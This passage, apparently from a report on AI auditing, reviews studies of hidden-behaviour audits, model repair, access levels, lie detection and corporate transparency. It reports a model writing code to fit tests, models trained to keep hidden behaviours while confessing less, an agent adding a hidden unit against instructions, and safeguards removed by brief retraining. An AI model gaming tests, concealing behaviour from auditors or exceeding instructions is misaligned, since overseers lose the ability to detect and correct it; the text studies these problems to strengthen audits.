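In the three best set-ups, a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. This apparently explains why they did best, since the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own prompts. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without this help, the agent never used the tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but doesn't help the investigator reach the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the investigating agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Shifting activations towards honesty caused a different problem, because the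 altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Five tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents and the milder concealment method. In one group of 16 runs, adding a sparse autoencoder raised the number that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8. But on models with the stronger concealment training, the five tools lowered average success by about 4 points. An auditing firm that tested its tools only on the easy models would overestimate how well they work.

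A more capable investigator would probably make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. It is less clear whether success on these models carries over to faults that nobody planted. The researchers taught each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than a real audit, where each wrong accusation wastes time.

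### Evidence from the wrong case

An investigator may also reach a correct conclusion but cite evidence that doesn't support it. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using 60 passages from laws and other documents on AI policy. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, wrote ten reports on the obligations, rights and exceptions in each passage, with only the accompanying evidence changing between reports.

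Some of this evidence, such as important sentences, came from the text itself. The rest described activity inside another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, including the labels of active sparse-autoencoder features. In one condition, Yoo secretly replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different passage. In four of the conditions, reviewers scored the reports for all 60 passages from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

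| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When the internal evidence came from the wrong passage, 39 of the 60 reports were still largely correct because the auditor could read the right passage, but these 39 reports seriously misused the internal evidence. Only three of them warned that the evidence was weak. Reports cited an average of 9.65 pieces of evidence from the wrong passage and 10.13 from the right one, so the number of citations is not a useful sign of quality.

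Even the right internal evidence could add little in this experiment, because a lawyer doesn't need to know which features were active in Gemma to work out what a law requires. Such evidence could be essential in an investigation of a model's hidden behaviour. The auditor was also far less capable than the best models of 2026. But any firm that sells AI-written audits could easily run the same control by swapping the evidence. If a report's conclusions and confidence stay the same after the swap, the evidence isn't supporting them.

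### Editing a readable model

After inspectors find a fault, someone has to correct it without creating others. This is easiest in an additive model, where a person can change one curve and leave the rest alone. *Interpretability, Then What?*, by Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit these curves on screen.

In one session, a doctor edited a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, using data on 26,564 patients. The model's estimated risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104 °F (about 39.5 to 40 °C), perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The doctor flattened the dip, worried that a very sick child in this range might not trigger the alarm.

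Even a simple edit can have side effects. For example, changing the curve for old age affects more women than men because women live longer. GAM Changer displays the characteristics of the affected patients and recalculates accuracy for selected subgroups, which makes harmful edits easier to notice. It can also undo any change. The doctor still has to judge whether the new curve is medically right.

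Measuring accuracy on old records can't answer that question. An edited pneumonia model may predict past deaths less accurately because the asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care and survived. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is good for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model would be riskier than editing the finished curve. Wheezing and chronic lung disease often accompany asthma, so the new model could learn much of the same pattern from the columns for those conditions.

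### Retraining a network or changing its weights

In a neural network, one weight can affect every patient's estimate. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, measured the consequences in a network with 209 weights, trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The training data left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 percent of patients, as might happen if families took them home to die. This made the network's z (the log-odds of death) 1.60 too low for these women, so a woman whose risk should have been 50 percent got an estimate of 17 percent.

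The researchers compared several repairs. All of those in the table started with the affected group already identified.

| Repair | Average change in z for the affected women | Average size of change for other patients | Error left for the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the whole network | +1.20 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| Script that edits selected weights | +1.51 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a calculator | +1.48 to +1.49 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.11 |

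The script reused the hidden unit, out of the network's 16, that it could remove with the least damage, and made it respond to women farmers over 65. It then recalculated the output layer's weights to preserve the other predictions as far as possible. This changed only 29 weights. Further training changed 207, and the network still estimated a 40 percent risk for a woman whose risk should be 50 percent.

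Every repair also changed the predictions for the other 96 percent of patients. For someone with a risk of 50 percent, a change of 0.13 in z shifts the risk by about 3 percentage points, and a change of 0.20 shifts it by about 5. A hospital might accept this to correct a large error, but it should then retest the whole network.

Astra was worse at repairing faults than at finding them. Without the calculator, it chose the wrong group in all three runs in which it had to find the fault itself. When the researchers asked it to raise z by exactly 1.6 for the affected women and leave everyone else unchanged, it added 0.8 for every patient. A smooth network can't make such a sharp distinction exactly, and this answer keeps the largest error for any patient as small as possible, but it is absurd as a medical repair. In later runs with a stated tolerance, Astra sometimes added a hidden unit against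 its instructions.

These results come from one tiny network and simulated patients, so the sizes of the side effects won't carry over to large models. Large models have more spare capacity for a narrow repair but also far more behaviour to check.

### Correcting a language model

Developers can change a language model's behaviour while it runs by shifting its activations, which leaves the weights untouched and can be switched off at once. The side effects are often easy to see. In Steerling-8B, for example, the text got worse. AuditBench also found that stronger shifts made answers less coherent, and that even the strength chosen for honesty produced false confessions. Changing activations is therefore better suited to experiments and temporary fixes than to permanent repairs of faults that appear in many situations.

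Retraining can change more of the model's behaviour, but it may remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues produced this outcome deliberately. They took conversations in which an AI had confessed, rewrote the admissions, and trained their models on the results, along with examples of the hidden behaviour so that the models would keep it. The models confessed much less often but still behaved badly. A developer trying to remove the behaviour could have believed that the repair had worked if they had checked only by asking the model about it.

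Such a developer would also have made the next audit harder. Audit success was lowest, at 22.2 percent on average, for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger concealment training. To find out whether retraining has fixed a fault, a developer needs to test the behaviour itself in situations that the training did not include.

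## How much access an audit needs

A developer checking its own repair can test the model, read its activations and search its training data. Outsiders usually have less access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), academic researchers and campaign groups typically get black-box access, trusted third-party auditors get grey-box access, and regulators get grey-box or white-box access. Whether this is enough depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

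### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. One reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen everyday prompts and it handles all of them safely. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent (the usual 95 percent upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail 100,000 times daily. Random prompts also reveal little about failures that somebody has to trigger on purpose, for example with a secret phrase.

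White-box access makes it much faster to search for such failures. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of an image's 10,000 pixels to alter to make a model misread it. With black-box access, she can change one pixel at a time, which takes about 10,000 queries. With the weights, a program can calculate the effect of a small change to each pixel in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few queries. The list of these effects is called the gradient. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by gradient searches on open models and then worked on the closed ones. This is evidence that gradients are useful, but it also means that a black-box auditor can sometimes use attacks found on open models.

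A black-box auditor also can't tell a model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate program that checks its answers, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without that program. The auditor can't find out how easily someone could retrain the model to misbehave, either. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives this as an example of matching access to purpose, since auditors who want to know how robust a model's safeguards are benefit from having the weights.

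Casper and colleagues' example of what interpretability adds is less convincing. An auditor suspects that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each want to hear. If she wants to rule this out, black-box tests can only give her examples in which it doesn't happen. With white-box access, she could train a classifier to tell from the model's activations which users had said they were conservative. If every such classifier failed, the chatbot could hardly be adapting its answers to their politics. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely reassure anyone, because a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly record that in its activations, whether or not it flatters the user.

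The argument for outside-the-box access is easier to accept. Researchers who examined popular training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. They could not have established that it was there by any number of queries to a finished model. Documents also help auditors decide what to test. For example, if auditors learn from them that an unrepresentative group produced the training data, they know which biases to look for first.

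### What outsiders have found from outputs alone

Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on the AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and as a general claim it is, although some questions are about outputs.

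One such question is whether Facebook shows job advertisements equally to men and women. Meta, which owns Facebook, does not publish how its advertising algorithm works, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. Global Witness, a campaign organisation, therefore posted real job advertisements in several countries in 2022 and 2023 and looked at who saw them. Men accounted for 90.9 percent of the views for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women for 78.6 percent of the views for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

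Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled in February 2025 that Meta had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination. The tests established a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to refute, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta rejects, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

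The tests didn't show why the gap arose. The algorithm learns from what users click on, so their habits may explain part of the gap. MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged the algorithm can also use data on gender. The complainants lacked the access to separate these causes, but they didn't have to, because the legal presumption left it to Meta, which had the inside information, to explain the gap.

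*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and exposes less of the owner's information than deeper access does. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor tests the version that customers use and the firm treats the auditor's queries like any others.

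Some disputes remain however much access the auditor has. The news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a check that confirmed both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. In the invented example below, 60 percent of people in each group who are scored as high risk are later arrested, as are 20 percent of those scored as low risk.

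| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, later arrested | 300 | 120 |
| Scored low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, later arrested | 100 | 160 |
| Share of people never arrested who were scored high risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

The score is equally accurate for both groups by the developer's measure, but it is three times as likely to wrongly flag a member of group A as a member of the other group. An auditor with the weights would get the same results, and somebody would still have to decide which kind of fairness the law requires.

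### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps an auditor compared with more queries or more computing power. They simulated each auditor with a small neural network, which they trained on cases with known answers and tested on new ones. They varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it had, and how many weights its own network contained. They ran every combination 64 times, with different data and random starting points.

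A level curve connects all the combinations of access and queries that give the same score, as a contour line on a map connects points at the same height. In one test on lies, an auditor with 560 transcripts and only their text scored about 0.81, as did an auditor with 300 transcripts that also had the probabilities the model gave to its words. These combinations lie on the same level curve, so in this test access to the probabilities made up for having about 260 fewer transcripts. Extra queries can't replace access when no number of them would reach the same score.

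### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a lender's model approves 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, its fairness gap is 0.20. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs each. The auditors, which had 500 to 200,000 weights, could make 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Some received only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions. Others also received its raw score, and those with the most access received all three of its hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

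More access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditors with at least 10,000 weights, and a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

The benefit of more queries follows from basic statistics. Suppose an auditor splits *n* queries evenly between the groups and subtracts one approval rate from the other. If the model approves about half of each group, the standard error of the result is

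1/√n

or 0.10 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. Seeing the hidden layers doesn't add anybody to the sample.

The benefit of computing power may be partly an artefact. In the main version, the auditor received the queries and the distance between every pair of them, a total of 5,450 numbers for 100 queries, so a network with about 10,000 weights could have only two neurons in each layer. Three other ways of presenting the data gave similar results, but a person can subtract one average from another with hardly any computing power.

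### Answers the firm has swapped

The second task tested auditors against a dishonest firm. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant and the lender wants an auditor to think the model approved her. The lender can run the model on a similar applicant who gets approved and report that result as hers. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a similar input for which the classifier gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

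Auditors who saw only the predictions did no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.50), no matter how many queries or weights they had. On average, adding access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains information about the applicant that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but more computing power rarely did.

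The score of 0.50 nearly follows from the design. Each query appeared twice, once with the true prediction and once with the opposite one, and an auditor who knows nothing else about the classifier has no reason to prefer either. The firm also took confidence into account when choosing which input to swap in. When the researchers used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, regardless of confidence, that input's raw score was usually close to zero, and auditors who could see the score detected the swap almost perfectly.

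A real auditor could also submit the same application through the lender's public website and compare the answers. This takes only black-box access, but it works only if the lender doesn't recognise her. If she had the weights and the inputs, she could settle the matter by rerunning the model, provided the lender uses those weights. None of the simulated auditors had the weights, so the experiment probably understates the value of full white-box access for this task.

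### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing lies from honest replies, averaged over the four models, for auditors with the most computing power.

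| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 300 | 560 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better (AUROC 0.92) than one with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities but no hidden layer (0.90). An auditor with only text scored 0.86. Access beyond the first hidden layer added little. With 3,000 transcripts, giving the auditor 25 times more weights raised the average AUROC by at most 0.035. The auditor's size mattered more with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, where the AUROC varied by 0.07 to 0.10 between auditors of different sizes, depending on the language model.

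The averages don't show how much the models differ. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without it gave 0.88. For Mistral, the same comparison gave 0.85 and 0.88. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of only one of these models could get them badly wrong for the other.

The auditors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With 3,000 transcripts and all six layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The next table breaks this down, with a dash where no data existed.

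| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing itself as the opposite of what it usually claims to be | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the auditors had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces in the hidden layers. Those traces would be missing when the model lies about the dangerous questions, because nobody tells it to. This would also explain why auditors with hidden-layer access did slightly worse on new lies, on average, with 3,000 transcripts than with 100. Adding the hidden layers to the word probabilities also lowered the score on wrong answers by Llama and Mistral. An auditing firm can easily produce thousands of labelled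 lies by ordering a model to lie, but it shouldn't expect the resulting detector to catch lies that the model tells for other reasons.

The comparison is also unfair to black-box auditing. The text-only auditor received compressed counts of the word pieces in each question and reply, and it had no knowledge of the world. When instructed to deceive, Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a traditional Kyrgyz dish. An auditor who knew that Bishkek is a city could detect that lie from the text. For the dangerous questions, the dataset's builders established what each model believed by asking it under neutral conditions, which also takes only black-box access. This would work for an auditor too, unless the model also lies under neutral conditions. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do better with the same resources, so their scores are minimums.

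### Outputs and what produced them

These results fit a distinction between facts about a model's outputs and facts about what produced them. A fairness gap is a fact about outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them can measure it. Whether a firm swapped an answer depends on what produced the output, and the same "yes" could have come from either applicant. Identifying a lie requires both kinds of fact. The text may show that a statement is false, but whether it is a lie depends on whether the model had the correct information.

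The 2025 auditing contest fits this pattern too, since the one team that failed to find the model's hidden objective could only query the model. But an auditor can still learn a lot about causes without white-box access by changing one input at a time, and AI agents with only black-box access found nearly all the flaws that Liu and Yang had planted in their stroke models.

The exact number of queries that a type of access can replace will be different in real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the simulated auditors learned from cases with known answers, which real auditors often lack. The simulated auditors also could not ask follow-up questions or see any weights, training data or company records. Still, the results are a good reason for regulators to specify the number of queries and the computing power an auditor receives, as well as the type of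 access. An auditor who can see every weight but is limited to 100 queries could do a worse fairness audit than one with black-box access and 10,000 queries.

### Levels of assurance

An auditor of a whole company also has to decide how much of what the company says to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues warn of abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are true of the part examined but not of the company as a whole. For example, the auditor may test the public chatbot thoroughly while a riskier model runs inside the company, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each leaving less room for these errors than the one before, and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

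| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with output probabilities and chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to the main systems; internal safety documents; samples of test logs; interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
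| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues list level 1 as black-box access, but it includes output probabilities and the chain of thought, so it counts as grey-box access as defined earlier. In January 2026, only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

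The level of access an audit needs depends on the question. Measuring a fairness gap takes many queries and little else, so paying for a level 3 audit would waste most of the money. But auditors can't learn from queries whether a company followed its own rules before a release, which is part of the case for embedded assessors. The last table lists the least access normally needed to answer each question. Its levels are approximate and based on the access that Brundage and colleagues list for each.

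| Audit question | Least access needed | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box, with enough queries | 1 |
| Will the system give dangerous instructions when users ask in ordinary ways? | Black-box | 1 |
| Does the model's written reasoning mention a planted hint? | Grey-box, with the full chain of thought | 1 |
| Did the firm run its safety tests as it described? | Outside-the-box (test records), plus enough access to repeat some of the tests | 2 |
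| Did the firm follow its own rules before a release? | Outside-the-box (decision records and interviews with staff) | 2 |
| Did the reported answer come from this model and this input? | White-box, to rerun the model | 3 |
| Could a little further training remove the safeguards? | White-box, or an interface that allows retraining | 3 |
| Does the training data contain illegal material? | Outside-the-box (the training data) | 2 for a sample, 3 for all of it |
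| Has the firm trained a model it hasn't disclosed? | Outside-the-box (complete records of computer use) | 3, or 4 if the firm may have falsified the records |
| Were the facts behind one person's refusal correct? | Outside-the-box (the log of that decision) | None, because the levels rate companies and not single decisions |

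## Why firms keep systems secret, and how strong the reasons are

An auditor who needs training data or internal test records can get them only if the owner agrees or a law compels disclosure. Owners who refuse usually give a reason, such as protecting a trade secret or stopping people from cheating the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that courts and regulators should not take these reasons at face value. They see anyone who makes important decisions about people as an agent of the public, and agents have interests of their own. A lender can cite trade secrecy because rivals would copy its formula, but also because the formula is poor and it doesn't want to pay for a better one.

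### How much the leading developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent scores.

| Edition | Companies scored | Contacted companies that submitted reports | Average score | Highest score |
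|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Not asked | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 74% | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 30% | 41 | 95 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that Mistral's transparency score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points each. Only IBM and Writer improved significantly.

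The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024, companies could earn points by publishing new information in reports written for the index. In 2025, the researchers left only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several stricter. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025.

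IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM met all 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources used to build its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could disclose as much with as little harm to its business. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at about $10 million, and it sells mostly to other businesses, so it probably had less to lose. Wan and colleagues found that the developers believed to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

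### Trade secrets and development costs

Suppose a lender spends €5 million on a scoring method that raises its profits by €1 million a year. It needs five years to recover the money. If it has to publish the method and rivals copy it after one year, the lender loses most of its investment, and other lenders may decide not to invest.

Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument only where disclosure would stop a developer from recovering its costs. A public agency that builds its own system does not need to recover its costs from customers. If the agency orders a custom system, the developer can include the cost of research in the price. Commercial developers may also be able to rely on patents, copyright or the advantage of being first to market.

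Trade secrets also normally last only until a rival invents the same thing or works it out from the product. A manufacturer's rivals can buy its machine and take it apart, and learning how it works tends to take longer if it was hard to develop. A credit agency's rivals can't do this, because its product is many separate decisions, and each applicant sees only her own. The agency may also have collected its data cheaply in the course of business, while rivals can't get the data at any reasonable price. The agency's secret can therefore last much longer than its investment justifies.

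The case for secrecy is strongest when a commercial system is accurate for every group of people it judges. Such a system probably took substantial investment, and rivals who copied it would have little reason to improve it. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg would not keep every part of the system secret. If Amazon had a perfect model for identifying the best engineers, it might reasonably hide the model's workings from Google, but they doubt that disclosing the model's data sources and labels would do much harm.

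Frontier developers' rivals catch up quickly despite the secrecy. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best models with downloadable weights are about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap might be even shorter without secrecy, so its shortness is not a good argument for publishing technical details immediately. But it weakens the objection to publishing them a year after release, unless the developer still uses the same methods in its newest models.

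Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Developers who give their weights away are not trying to recover the model's cost by keeping it secret. They may withhold the recipe because they want to keep it for their next model or because they are worried about lawsuits.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival doesn't always need the owner's files to copy a model. Suppose a lender's website uses logistic regression with two inputs and displays the estimated risk *p*. The rival can recover z, the weighted sum behind it, because

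z = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Invented applicant | Displayed risk | z | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs 0 | 12% | −2 | b = −2 |
| First input 1, second 0 | 27% | −1 | w₁ = 1 |
| First input 0, second 1 | 5% | −3 | w₂ = −1 |

Three queries are enough to recover the whole model. A formula with 250 criteria would take 251 queries, if the website displays exact risks and accepts any combination of inputs. Explanations make copying even easier. If a lender tells an applicant exactly how much a missed payment changed her z, it has disclosed the weight on missed payments.

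Tramèr and co-authors demonstrated such attacks on commercial services in 2016. They needed 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree trained on German credit data. Large language models are much harder to copy exactly. In 2024, Carlini and co-authors recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using the scores the models gave to possible next tokens. That layer is only a small part of a model, but OpenAI and Google responded by restricting what their services return. Such restrictions can also reduce what auditors with grey-box access see.

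Distillation copies a model's abilities, not its weights, by training another model on its answers. Early results were mixed. In 2023, Gudibande and co-authors found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well but did little to close the gap in factual accuracy.

Distillation works much better with written reasoning. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47.0 percent on a mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after training on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but a rival with the same examples could presumably have done the same. This is strong evidence that hiding reasoning text from ordinary customers protects something valuable.

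The risk that a rival will copy a system by training its own model on the system's answers, known as distillation, doesn't justify keeping everything about it secret. Distillation requires a large number of answers, which any paying customer can collect, and a list of data sources or a safety test report would hardly help. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement also adds little risk to a service that already answers millions of strangers. The risk is greater for a credit agency that scores only real people, because an auditor allowed to submit invented profiles could use the scores to copy the formula, an opportunity rivals don't have. The agency could reasonably limit the number of queries or have the auditor work on its premises.

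### Gaming by the people judged

Owners also claim that people would cheat if they knew how a system worked. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure makes harmful gaming more likely only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.
2. The disclosed information concerns something people can change to improve their chances.
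3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change makes them look more deserving without making them so.

The conditions build on *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, an earlier article in which Cofone and Strandburg called blanket claims about gaming overblown. The table applies the last three conditions to a credit score, which is always an imperfect stand-in for whether someone will repay.

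| Input | Can the applicant change it? | Is it worth the cost? | Would she look safer without being safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | – | – |
| Paying bills on time | Yes | Often | No, she probably becomes a safer borrower |
| Number of credit cards | Yes | Yes, if cancelling is free | Quite possibly |

Only the number of credit cards raises a real concern. The lender could keep that input's weight secret and publish the rest, or replace the input with something harder to fake. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Almost anyone can meet a requirement to have once volunteered for ten hours, but few people without that devotion will volunteer ten hours a week for five years to qualify. The stricter test is more accurate and harder to game, so the charity can safely publish it.

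An accurate system can be easy to game if the connection it relies on is accidental. Suppose police identify gang members by watching who enters a hideout that only the gang uses. The method works well until the gang learns about it and moves. There is also a good case for secrecy in tax audits, because people who knew which returns the authorities check could hide income elsewhere. That justifies keeping the rules from taxpayers, but an independent inspector could still see them.

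Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent gaming, either. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study in which Uber drivers used online groups to work out how to game the company's system, and Uber kept closing the loopholes. They also cite research by Qiaochu Wang and co-authors, who found that publishing a model can make its predictions more accurate even when gaming takes little effort. That result won't hold everywhere, but it shows that disclosure doesn't always make predictions worse.

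In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg says she and Cofone suspected that the gaming argument was sometimes "being used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy. A regulator can use the four conditions to check whether an owner is doing this. An owner with a real concern should be able to name the input people would change and explain why changing it would be easy and misleading.

### Privacy, security and lawsuits

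Publishing all of a model's training data could seriously harm people's privacy, because the data may contain medical records, private messages or customers' files. Keeping the data secret doesn't fully protect these people, because models memorise some of it. In 2023, Nasr and co-authors spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages it had memorised word for word.

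Privacy is a good reason not to publish individual records, but it can't explain most of what developers withhold. The total size of a dataset reveals nothing about any person, yet only 5 of the 13 companies in the index disclosed it. Cofone and Strandburg suggest publishing the sources of the data and statistics on how well the data represent the population. An auditor who must look for illegal material needs the records themselves, but can search them on the company's computers.

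Firms keep systems secret partly for security. Criminals could use a detailed description of a model's safeguards to get around them, and thieves who stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This is a strong reason to keep a dangerous model's weights from the public.

Security is a weaker reason for withholding general information. Eight of the 13 companies earned a point in the index for describing how they protect their weights from theft, where one might expect secrecy to matter most. Wan and colleagues think disclosing this level of detail reduces security little, if at all. They point out that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing other things, both earned the point.

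Fear of lawsuits may explain more of developers' secrecy than the other reasons do, though developers rarely claim that avoiding lawsuits benefits the public. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over training data, and a published list of sources would help future plaintiffs. Only IBM disclosed the licensed sources of its data, although news organisations have reported many licensing deals.

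Companies' choices about which test results to publish fit the same explanation. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, which help sell the product. Only four tested for risks before release and published those results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits by injured customers more likely. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

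Keeping a system secret to avoid liability is rational for a company, but avoiding liability is a poor reason to give a court or regulator. The law makes companies liable partly so that they will avoid causing harm, and they have less reason to avoid harm that nobody can discover. A company may still fear weak claims that are expensive to fight. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by limiting how plaintiffs may use information from mandatory reports, though such limits might also block some justified claims.

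### Error rates as a trigger for further disclosure

Regulators can't easily tell an honest claim of secrecy from a self-serving one without seeing the secret. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with how often a system makes each kind of mistake for each group of people, which is of little use to rivals or cheats. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who will default. In the invented example below, half the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay.

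| Lender | Good borrowers refused (A / B) | Bad borrowers approved (A / B) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
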